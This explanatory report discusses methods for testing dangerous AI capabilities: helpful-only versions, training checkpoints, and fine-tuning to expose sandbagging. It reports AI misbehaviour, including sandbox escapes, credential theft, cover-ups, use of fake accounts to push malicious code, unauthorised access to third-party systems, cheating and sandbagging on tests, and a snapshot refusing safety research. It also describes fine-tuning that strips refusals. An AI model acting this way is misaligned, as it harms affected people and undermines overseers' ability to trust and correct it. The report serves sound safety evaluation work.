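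Refusals probably had little to do with the result, because the tasks were harmless. The virus was an adeno-associated virus that causes no disease and carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, adds in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that this virus cannot replicate by itself and is generally easier to build than influenza. The participants' chat logs show a different problem, which is that the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents in the DNA assembly task.

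The trial's harmless tasks also limit its use in an inability argument. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus would ask about steps that a release model might refuse to discuss. The trial did not measure how much a helpful-only model would help with those steps.

The trial's low statistical power is a larger weakness. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only around 6% of each group succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

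Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

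The participants' skill at using the models also affected the results. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's leaders explains that such trials measure a combination of a model's maximum capability and people's ability to use it, and that nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate real-world effects. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models diagnose failed experiments. Participants who used the models more were not more likely to succeed at cell culture, so extra effort alone might not have closed the elicitation gap.

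The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make an average novice many times more successful at harmless tasks. It does not set an upper limit on what a more skilled user, a newer model or a helpful-only version could achieve. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

Repeating the trial for every release would be hard. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's author suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. He expects adding another model to be straightforward once a trial has its participants, so a future trial could include a helpful-only version. Comparing it properly with the release model would still take more participants, because so few succeeded in 2025.

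### Objections to relying on helpful-only models

Helpful-only models can still refuse. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, as the equivalent version of Mythos 5 had. It judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but "a small fraction" is too vague for a reviewer to check that judgement. Anthropic describes the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 as having "reduced safety training", so it could also still refuse some tasks.

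A reviewer can count every openly refused task as solved to get a worst case. If the helpful-only version in the invented example had solved 40 tasks and refused 6, the worst case would be 46 out of 200, or 23%. The upper end of the 95% interval would be about 29%, still under the threshold. With 8 refusals, the upper end would be just over 30%, and the reviewer would be undecided again. The reviewer therefore needs the number of refusals on the test, and also has to read a sample of the failed attempts for signs that the model was holding back.

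More seriously, the helpful-only version may be less capable than the released model. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below its threshold for new biological weapons partly because testers found that it produced weak original ideas, overoptimistic plans and numerical errors. Most of the testers used the helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version. If so, the tests made the released model look safer than it is.

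Anthropic responds that it also readily observed similar weaknesses in the final Mythos 5.1, and that it ran the automated tests for new biological weapons on that version too. It acknowledges that the mismatch modestly reduces its confidence and is working to fix the problem. This response is reasonable but incomplete, because Anthropic does not quantify the difference.

A reviewer could estimate that number with harmless tasks that need similar skills. In one such task from Anthropic's evaluation, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from an engineered fungus. The release model would probably help with most of this work, so a reviewer could give some teams the helpful-only version and others the release version and compare the results. On automated tests, the reviewer could count a task as solved if either version solves it, which gives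 a cautious score even when the versions have different strengths.

Developers can also object that a helpful-only score overstates the risk of the product they sell. This objection is fair if someone presents the score as an estimate of what customers can do. Reviewers can address it by labeling the score as a measure of capability without refusals and reporting the release version's score next to it.

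The product's safeguards may also remove less risk than the objection implies. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that, despite the models' safeguards, novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. On several benchmarks, the novices with AI also outperformed trained experts.

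## Training checkpoints

A helpful-only model shows what one version can do when it doesn't refuse. Checkpoints, which developers also call snapshots, show how ability and behaviour changed while the developer was making the model. A reviewer might ask for them for any of these reasons:

- **To stand in for the release.** The final model isn't ready, so the reviewer tests a late snapshot.
- **To see a trend.** The reviewer tests a series of checkpoints to find out when a dangerous ability appears and how fast it grows.
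- **To explain a low score.** The final model does badly on a dangerous task, and the reviewer tests an earlier version to find out why.

A statement that testers "had access to multiple snapshots" could refer to any of the three. One late snapshot can't show a trend, and a series that stops a month before release gives little information about the last month of training.

### A late snapshot in place of the release

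If a developer gives testers 20 business days without delaying the release, the version they test will be about four weeks old on release day. Charnock and colleagues warn that the released model may by then be too different for the results to apply. A longer test is more thorough but has to start on a less finished model.

If a snapshot completes a dangerous task, a reviewer should assume that the released model can too, unless the developer shows otherwise. If the snapshot fails, the reviewer can assume that the released model would also fail only if later training added nothing relevant. In the inequality *S* + *G* + *D* < *T*, any gain from later training is part of the elicitation gap, *G*.

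The tester therefore needs to know how much training remained after the snapshot and what that training rewarded. Two weeks of reinforcement learning on programming could make a model noticeably better at cyberattacks, while a short run to improve its tone probably wouldn't. The tester also needs to know whether the developer later changed the model's tools or let it reason for longer. The best check is to run a sample of the same tasks on the release version, with the same prompts and computing budget. A day or two of testing may be enough.

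Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly a result can go out of date. In May 2026, a month after the model's launch, AISI tested a newer checkpoint on two cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps). Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Tech Jack Solutions gives the April checkpoint's score on the first range as 3 of 10, but calls the figures only partly verified.

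The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weak evidence by itself, because two versions that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more in about a quarter of comparisons. The first completion of the second range is stronger evidence. A reviewer who had relied on the April checkpoint would have reported that the model couldn't complete that range.

Late training can change a model's willingness to do a task as well as its ability. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to work on safety-related research. The released model might refuse more or less often, so a reviewer can't assume it has the same refusal rate as the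 snapshot.

### A series of checkpoints during training

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company tested the model throughout training to see how capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk developed. Anthropic tested several snapshots that had gone through broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. This is a good design because reviewers can track ability across the helpful-only snapshots and compare them with the safety-trained ones to see how much safety training lowers the scores. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots by default, so readers mostly see how the models performed at the end of training.

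Scores from different training checkpoints are hard to compare. An early checkpoint may not follow instructions, so its score can jump when the developer teaches it to answer questions, even if it has learned no new biology. Testers can reduce this problem by giving every checkpoint the same brief instruction training, or by measuring the probability each one assigns to the correct answer. They also need to keep the limit on computing during tests fixed, because AISI found that raising it changes both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

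The spacing of checkpoints also matters, because if a dangerous ability appears suddenly between two tests, the developer may already have used the model internally for weeks before anyone notices. Balesni and colleagues propose testing each time a model's general ability rises by a set amount. This handles the problem better than testing on fixed dates, provided that the dangerous ability rises along with general ability.

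Developers also use these tests to steer training, which weakens the final result as evidence. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist makes this point about the 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which describes running the same tests on many checkpoints and using the results to guide training. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic implicitly keeps training until enough tests pass and then releases that checkpoint. Any model released this way would pass most of its tests, even if the underlying problem remained.

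Testing more snapshots makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. If ten unsafe snapshots each have a 10% chance of passing and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real figure would usually be lower because snapshots from the same training run resemble each other, but this calculation leaves out the bias added by training towards the test. nostalgebraist was writing about alignment tests, but a developer could similarly add refusal training until a dangerous-capability score fell. A reviewer can guard against both problems by keeping some tests secret from the developer and running them only on the release candidate.

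Checkpoints can differ greatly in behaviour. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists sandbox escapes (breaking out of a closed test environment), credential theft and deliberate cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. The final model did these things far less. That may be real improvement, but a reviewer who sees only the final results can't tell how much of it would hold outside the tests that guided training.

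### An earlier version as a comparison

In an invented example, a reviewer gives 200 cyber tasks to three successive checkpoints, which solve 12 (6%), 28 (14%) and 62 (31%). The released model then solves 24 (12%).

The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 2.6-fold between the first two checkpoints and 2.8-fold between the next two. Another rise of that size would have given the released model a success rate of about 54%. That forecast isn't very reliable, but the 19-point fall from 31% needs explaining regardless. With 200 tasks at each stage, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

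| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The test conditions changed | Rerun the third checkpoint and the release with identical tasks, tools and computing budgets | The gap shrinks |
| The prompts suit the older version | Spend equal effort tuning prompts for the release | The release's score rises |
| The older version cheated | Read the transcripts of its 62 successes | Many successes exploited flaws in the test |
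| The release learned to refuse | Count its refusals, then test a helpful-only version | The score returns to near 31% |
| The release lost the ability | Give both versions harmless tasks that need the same skills | The release does worse on these too |
| The release is sandbagging | Give it the harmless tasks, then train it briefly on correct solutions | It does well on the harmless tasks, rarely refuses, and improves sharply on the dangerous ones after very little training |

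Cheating is on the list because AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Lost ability and sandbagging are the hardest to tell apart. If a developer deliberately removed only dangerous knowledge, the model's scores on harmless tasks would not drop, and they would not drop in a sandbagging model either. The reviewer then has to rely on the fine-tuning test, but fine-tuning can teach the model new abilities as well as reveal hidden ones.

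Several explanations may be true at once. Suppose that the release's 24 successes are all on tasks that the third checkpoint also solved, which leaves 38 tasks to explain. The transcripts show that the third checkpoint cheated on 6 of them. The release refused another 25 and got the last 7 wrong. A helpful-only version of the release solves 22 of the 25 refused tasks. Without refusals, the release's score is 46 out of 200, or 23%. Without cheating, the third checkpoint's score is 56, or 28%. Ten tasks remain unexplained, and until the reviewer can account for them, 28% is the safer estimate of ability.

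### When a model suspects a test

Comparing a model with its earlier versions has become more valuable as models have got better at recognising tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that help people catch misbehaving AI agents were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had expected. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a figure also given in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

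A tester would like to compare runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only about 8 runs in 200 would be free of suspicion, and those 8 might be unusual in other ways. An earlier version of the model that suspects tests less often could provide the missing comparison. A reviewer could use it when looking for the break in trend that Balesni and colleagues treat as a warning of sandbagging.

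The 96% figure comes from an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave, so it does not itself show that Mythos 5.2 underperformed on capability tests. A model that suspects a test may still try its hardest. The figure also does not show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. A separate measure in Anthropic's system card comes closer to showing that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the card includes little information about the direction or size of the effect.

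In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The older model's results suggest that Claude models don't all react this strongly. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it measures willingness to cheat rather than ability. In June, Anthropic had reported only modest behavioural effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model too seemed largely able to tell tests from real use.

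Comparing versions can still leave the cause open, because training changes many things at once. After Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code during an AISI test, AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested. To separate the two, testers would have to change the newer models' awareness while keeping everything else the same, which a comparison with an older checkpoint does not do.

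### Danger before release, and the cost of early tests

The strongest reason to test during training is that a model can do harm before its public release, as METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse a model in secret, and a model with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. A developer can end internal use or take a product offline, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the developer stores the weights. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest, and to forecast what their next models will be able to do. It still regards testing before release as probably necessary.

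Later events support METR's premise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real third party's systems in January 2026. An evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the test to the internet, and Anthropic didn't find the incident until August. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Both incidents arose from testing, so earlier and more frequent testing also creates more opportunities for accidents unless testers contain the models better.

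An early test can also be too short to reveal worrying behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only in the monitored internal use that followed.

AISI said in 2024 that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals across a system's life cycle. Most of the cost would come from running the checkpoints. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so storing ten copies is cheap. But to let outsiders query an old version, the developer has to load it onto many expensive chips that could be training or serving another model. Staff also have to set up and supervise the access, and Charnock and colleagues note that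 companies may lack people with the time or experience. Axios reports that rising computing costs are squeezing testers too.

A reviewer can limit the cost by running a short set of automated tests on every checkpoint and saving expert work for the release candidate and any checkpoint with a surprising score. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. The developer can also agree to keep certain checkpoints until the review ends and run them only if the reviewer finds an unexplained drop in scores.

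Developers can reasonably object to being judged on an unfinished model. Such a model may lack skills that the release will have, or behave badly in ways that later training fixes, as happened with Mythos Preview. The objection is weaker if the company already uses the checkpoint internally, because its staff and systems are exposed to the model as it is. A reviewer can judge whether the checkpoint is safe for internal use, and wait for the release candidate before judging the product.

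## Freedom to fine-tune the model under test

Developers make the helpful-only models and checkpoints that reviewers test. If reviewers are allowed to fine-tune, they can make their own versions and try what an adversary might try. The adversary could be someone who has stolen the weights, a customer of a fine-tuning service, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public). Fine-tuning is also the most direct way to check whether reviewers came close to the performance an adversary could get.

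Few developers report fine-tuning their models for capability tests. The EU's code of practice gives fine-tuning as an example of a state-of-the-art elicitation method. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared the code with what eight developers had published about their tests. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions. OpenAI reported custom post-training but didn't specify which tests used it. Google DeepMind reported tools, scaffolding and repeated attempts, but no fine-tuning. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no elicitation methods.

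### Three kinds of fine-tuning

To find out whether a model can break into practice computer systems, testers can write full solutions to some of the exercises, including every command and the computer's replies. They then train the model on these solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and test it on exercises it has not seen. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely used way to recover hidden ability. To save computing power, testers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

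For some tasks, nobody can write a good solution, but a program or an expert can recognise one. Testers can then train the model by rewarding good solutions. In the simplest version, called expert iteration, the model attempts many tasks, the testers fine-tune it on its best attempts, and they repeat the process with the improved model.

Testers can also train away refusals to make their own helpful-only version, but this gives the model no practice at the dangerous tasks.

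### What permission to fine-tune has to include

A developer could grant "fine-tuning access" that is useless for a capability review by offering only the service it sells to businesses. That service is meant for tasks such as making a chatbot match a bank's style. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could jailbreak GPT-3.5. A developer that sells fine-tuning to the public therefore has good reason to screen customers' data, but the same screen would block a tester's data.

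| What the tester needs | Why | How a commercial service may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Their own training data | The examples must match the dangerous task | It may accept only short question-and-answer pairs, not long runs with tools |
| No content filter | A filter would remove the examples that the test depends on | It may reject harmful data, or filter the trained model's answers |
| Enough computing power | The training should match what the adversary could afford | It may cap the amount of data or the length of training |
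| Choice of settings | Poor settings can leave an ability hidden or damage the model | It may fix most of them |
| Tasks held back from training | Otherwise the score may measure memory | The developer may see the tasks and use them in later training |

The tester should also be able to start from a helpful-only version of the model and train it with reinforcement learning. A service that offers only supervised fine-tuning of the released model allows neither. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for testing models that users can modify, but warn that testers' datasets and methods could help attackers if they leaked.

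Too little fine-tuning can leave an ability hidden, and too much can make the model worse at everything. A tester therefore has to try several learning rates and training lengths, and measure the model's ordinary skills before and after. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that combines fine-tuning attacks with standard tests of harmful compliance and general capability, so a tester can see whether fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals or only made it less capable.

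### Restoring an ability that researchers had hidden

If a model's score rises after fine-tuning, testers can't easily tell whether the model already had the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding models' abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

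Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters (weights), and most of the weak models they imitated had 1 billion. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. The worked solutions for code and mathematics came from GPT-4.

On tasks with long answers, training on a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions weren't much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer carries little information. Training on one group of topics often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. Training on a topic outside the locked set was not very effective.

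The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on solutions from the weaker Llama 7B outperformed it, but often did far worse than they did with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of every person or model available to write solutions.

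Training by reward was less reliable. Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of expert iteration, in which a model made 640 attempts and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at the subject that it rarely produced a good answer to reward.

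The researchers added the lock by fine-tuning, which may make only shallow changes that more fine-tuning can easily undo. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained small models on an artificial task with the lock present from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still only a small amount. Abilities hidden in real models could be harder to restore, because the researchers had trained their models to be good at exactly the tasks they then hid.

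Later work has broadly confirmed the result. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared elicitation methods on models that researchers had made to sandbag. Fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability in that study, but adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activations did not, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026).

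Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their method sets one component of the model's internal state close to the value it has when the model answers honestly. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did, and needed only two to five pairs of examples. A setting found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the right adjustment depends on how the sandbagging arose, which a reviewer of a real model wouldn't know. It therefore looks more useful as a cross-check than as a replacement for fine-tuning.

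### What fine-tuning reveals about prompts nobody has tried

If a company keeps the weights secure and doesn't offer fine-tuning, its customers can attack the model only with prompts. Fine-tuning still helps reviewers, because they can't try every prompt and may miss the worst answer the model could give.

Che and colleagues asked whether attacks that change a model's weights or internal activations could help estimate what undiscovered prompts might achieve. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove chosen knowledge while preserving everything else. They saved eight versions for each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They tried to recover the models' knowledge of hazardous biology with five prompt attacks and six attacks on weights or activations.

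The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. These are the results for the best version from three of the methods:

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

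Guessing on these four-option questions would score 25%. A tester who could only write prompts would have concluded that the first model knew almost nothing about the subject. The third method seems to have held up well, but it badly damaged the model's ability to hold a normal conversation.

All the fine-tuning attacks were small, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps (a step is one update of the weights). For six of the eight methods, a single step was enough to raise the score by more than 25 percentage points.

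Che and colleagues ran two kinds of fine-tuning attack, which trained models on biology papers. The better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI also contributed private prompt attacks that most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 models and did worse on five. A fine-tuned score is therefore usually at least as high as the score that prompts can achieve, but this isn't guaranteed. All 65 models were derived from one fairly small model, so others may behave differently.

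### Fine-tuning and sandbagging in AISI's auditing game

In December 2025, researchers at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), which describes a contest between a "red team" that hid sandbagging in models and people who tried to find it. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One, called Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, did badly only on capture-the-flag exercises. The remaining three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to raise false suspicions.

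A "blue team" had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It then had 80 more hours with fine-tuning allowed. Training Cedar on a single correct solution, written by a stronger Claude model, raised its scores sharply and showed that it was sandbagging. By the end, the team had classified two of the five correctly.

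The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up training on the capture-the-flag exercises. The researchers later found that one worked solution would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. A reviewer with permission to fine-tune but only a few days to do it could make the same mistake.

Taylor and colleagues compared ten detection methods, some only after the game. Three relied on prompts and outputs: reading transcripts, looking for prompts that raised the score, and having the model write the user's side of a conversation. These were unreliable against the final models. Another four used the model's internals. Two were probes, simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception or sandbagging. Of the other two, one added random noise to the weights and the other broke the activations into interpretable features. These four methods showed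 some promise, but false alarms were a problem.

The last three methods used training. Training on a single solution to a task from the same test fully restored performance in both sandbagging models. Training on solutions to other kinds of task worked on Cedar but not on Oak, which was hiding only one skill. Training the models not to refuse raised neither model's performance and lowered most scores. Earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues', had found that training away refusals could work. Taylor and colleagues think one reason for the difference may be that the earlier training data were closer to the tests.

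These results are a good argument for letting testers use their own unfiltered data. If a model has a hidden skill at one dangerous task, the tester may need to train it on solutions to that task, the examples a content filter would be most likely to reject. Testing a helpful-only model without this training might not reveal the skill.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at proving its presence. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions after seeing a single solution. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always responded the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from its example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning in the short term to remove possible sandbagging, even if no one can show that it exists. Removal is often enough for an inability argument, because the reviewer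 mainly needs the higher score.

The evidence is still limited. The contest had one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same 70-billion-parameter original, which is weak by late-2026 standards. The tests also had clear right answers, but open-ended research may have no ideal solution to train on, and training on another model's solutions can disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own might resist training-based elicitation.

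### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The case for this kind of test is clearest for open-weight models. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* called worst-case capability tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. That month OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which it had tested this way. OpenAI's test is probably the closest a developer has come to testing an inability argument by fine-tuning.

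In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing. This adversary could continue training the open-weight model under test but could not have built it from scratch. OpenAI simulated the adversary by training a near-final checkpoint with its own most effective reinforcement learning methods.

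The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After they adjusted the settings a little, refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its scores on general science questions. They then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity.

The biology training combined specialist questions with practice using a web browser. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill.

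The cybersecurity training used 264 of the easier capture-the-flag exercises. The researchers used a second set to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions. The score on the professional exercises rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Without hints, the model solved none of the five simulated networks.

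Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs, and letting the model choose among several possible actions at each step. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which specialised training had not fixed.

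OpenAI had to decide whether the trained model reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. It compared the model with its closed model o3, which it had already judged below that level. The trained gpt-oss was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. In outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field.

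This is much better evidence than a test of the released model, particularly in cybersecurity, where several kinds of training failed to help. The biology conclusion is less certain because it depends on the earlier judgement of o3. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the biology documents OpenAI had removed might have added more.

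OpenAI also chose the tests, trained the model and judged the result. A government tester could check parts of this with its own secret tasks, but would need access to reinforcement learning on a similar scale to repeat all of it. A fine-tuning service that only accepts example answers would not be enough.

### Teaching a skill or revealing one

The main objection to these tests is that fine-tuning may teach the model a new skill rather than reveal one it already had. If a tester trains a model on hundreds of cyberattacks and it becomes good at carrying them out, the developer can reasonably say that the original model could not do so.

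Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform the task, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the skill. Asking a model to answer as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. By this definition, a skill that appears only after fine-tuning may not have been present in the original model, even if anyone with the weights could easily add it.

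Adding a missing ability to a model can take extensive fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested language models whose developers had removed text on dual-use biology from the pretraining data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' experiments, 16 steps or fewer undid unlearning. The difference suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge, whereas filtering had kept much of it from forming.

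*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example. The team, which included AISI researchers, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse on those proteins but barely changed their performance on others. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral sequences.

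Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The computation needed rose with model size, from 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters to 14–24 at 3 billion (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), so filtering might be a bigger obstacle in much larger models. In October 2026, AISI described the filtering as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

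A large number of steps can therefore make a model seem safer than it is. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, even though it takes 10,000 steps. Both estimates leave out the work of finding suitable data. This is easy for proteins, because most of the data are public, but could be hard for other dangerous skills. An attacker also has to know how to fine-tune a model.

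Testers usually first answer the objection by keeping training and test tasks separate. If the tasks differ enough, a model can't score well just by remembering answers. The tic-tac-toe result shows how a test can fail this condition. But separate tasks can't rule out real learning. A student who has learned algebra can solve equations that weren't in the lessons, and Maiwald and colleagues' models improved on viral proteins they had not seen in training.

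Testers can also look at how much training the model needed. A large gain from one or two examples suggests that the model already had the skill, while slow improvement over millions of tokens suggests that the training taught it. This clue is helpful but has exceptions in both directions. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples to restore hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, although the ability was certainly present. In the auditing game, training on a single example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but giving Oak its password raised it by only 13, so the extra gain came from something other than removing the sandbagging that the red team had installed.

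The tester can give the same training to a control, an honest model of similar general ability, and compare the gains. If both models improve by 10 percentage points, the gain is only weak evidence that the tested model was sandbagging. But a suitable control may not exist for a new frontier model, and honest models in the auditing game responded quite differently to the same kind of training.

Reviewers can instead match the training to the adversary's budget. If an adversary could add a skill for $80, a reviewer assessing that adversary doesn't need to know whether the skill was hidden in the model or new. The budget should include data and expertise as well as computing. For an open-weight model, it should be the budget of the most capable person likely to modify the model and share the result, because everyone else can then download it. People have already published many open-weight models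 with their refusals removed.

Reviewers have to use judgement in setting the budget. If it is too low, they will miss what a well-funded group could do, and if it is too high, they may attribute to the model skills that the group could have obtained without it. Training and hardware also get cheaper, so a budget that is realistic at release may be too small a year later.

In an invented example, a reviewer has 260 cyber tasks, keeps 200 for testing and treats a score of 30% or higher as dangerous. A helpful-only model solves 40 of the 200 (20%). After training on four worked solutions, it solves 46 (23%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 29%. After $50,000 of training on the other 60 tasks, it solves 76 (38%), with an interval of about 32% to 45%.

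The developer can't use an inability argument to justify publishing the weights if an adversary could realistically have $50,000 and similar data. It has a better case for a closed product with secure weights and no fine-tuning service, because customers can't carry out the longer training. The reviewer would still want to know how much of the rise from 23% to 38% was hidden ability that a clever prompt might reach, and could find out by testing the model at several points during the longer training. A sudden jump after the first few dozen examples would be more worrying for the closed product than a gradual rise to the same score.

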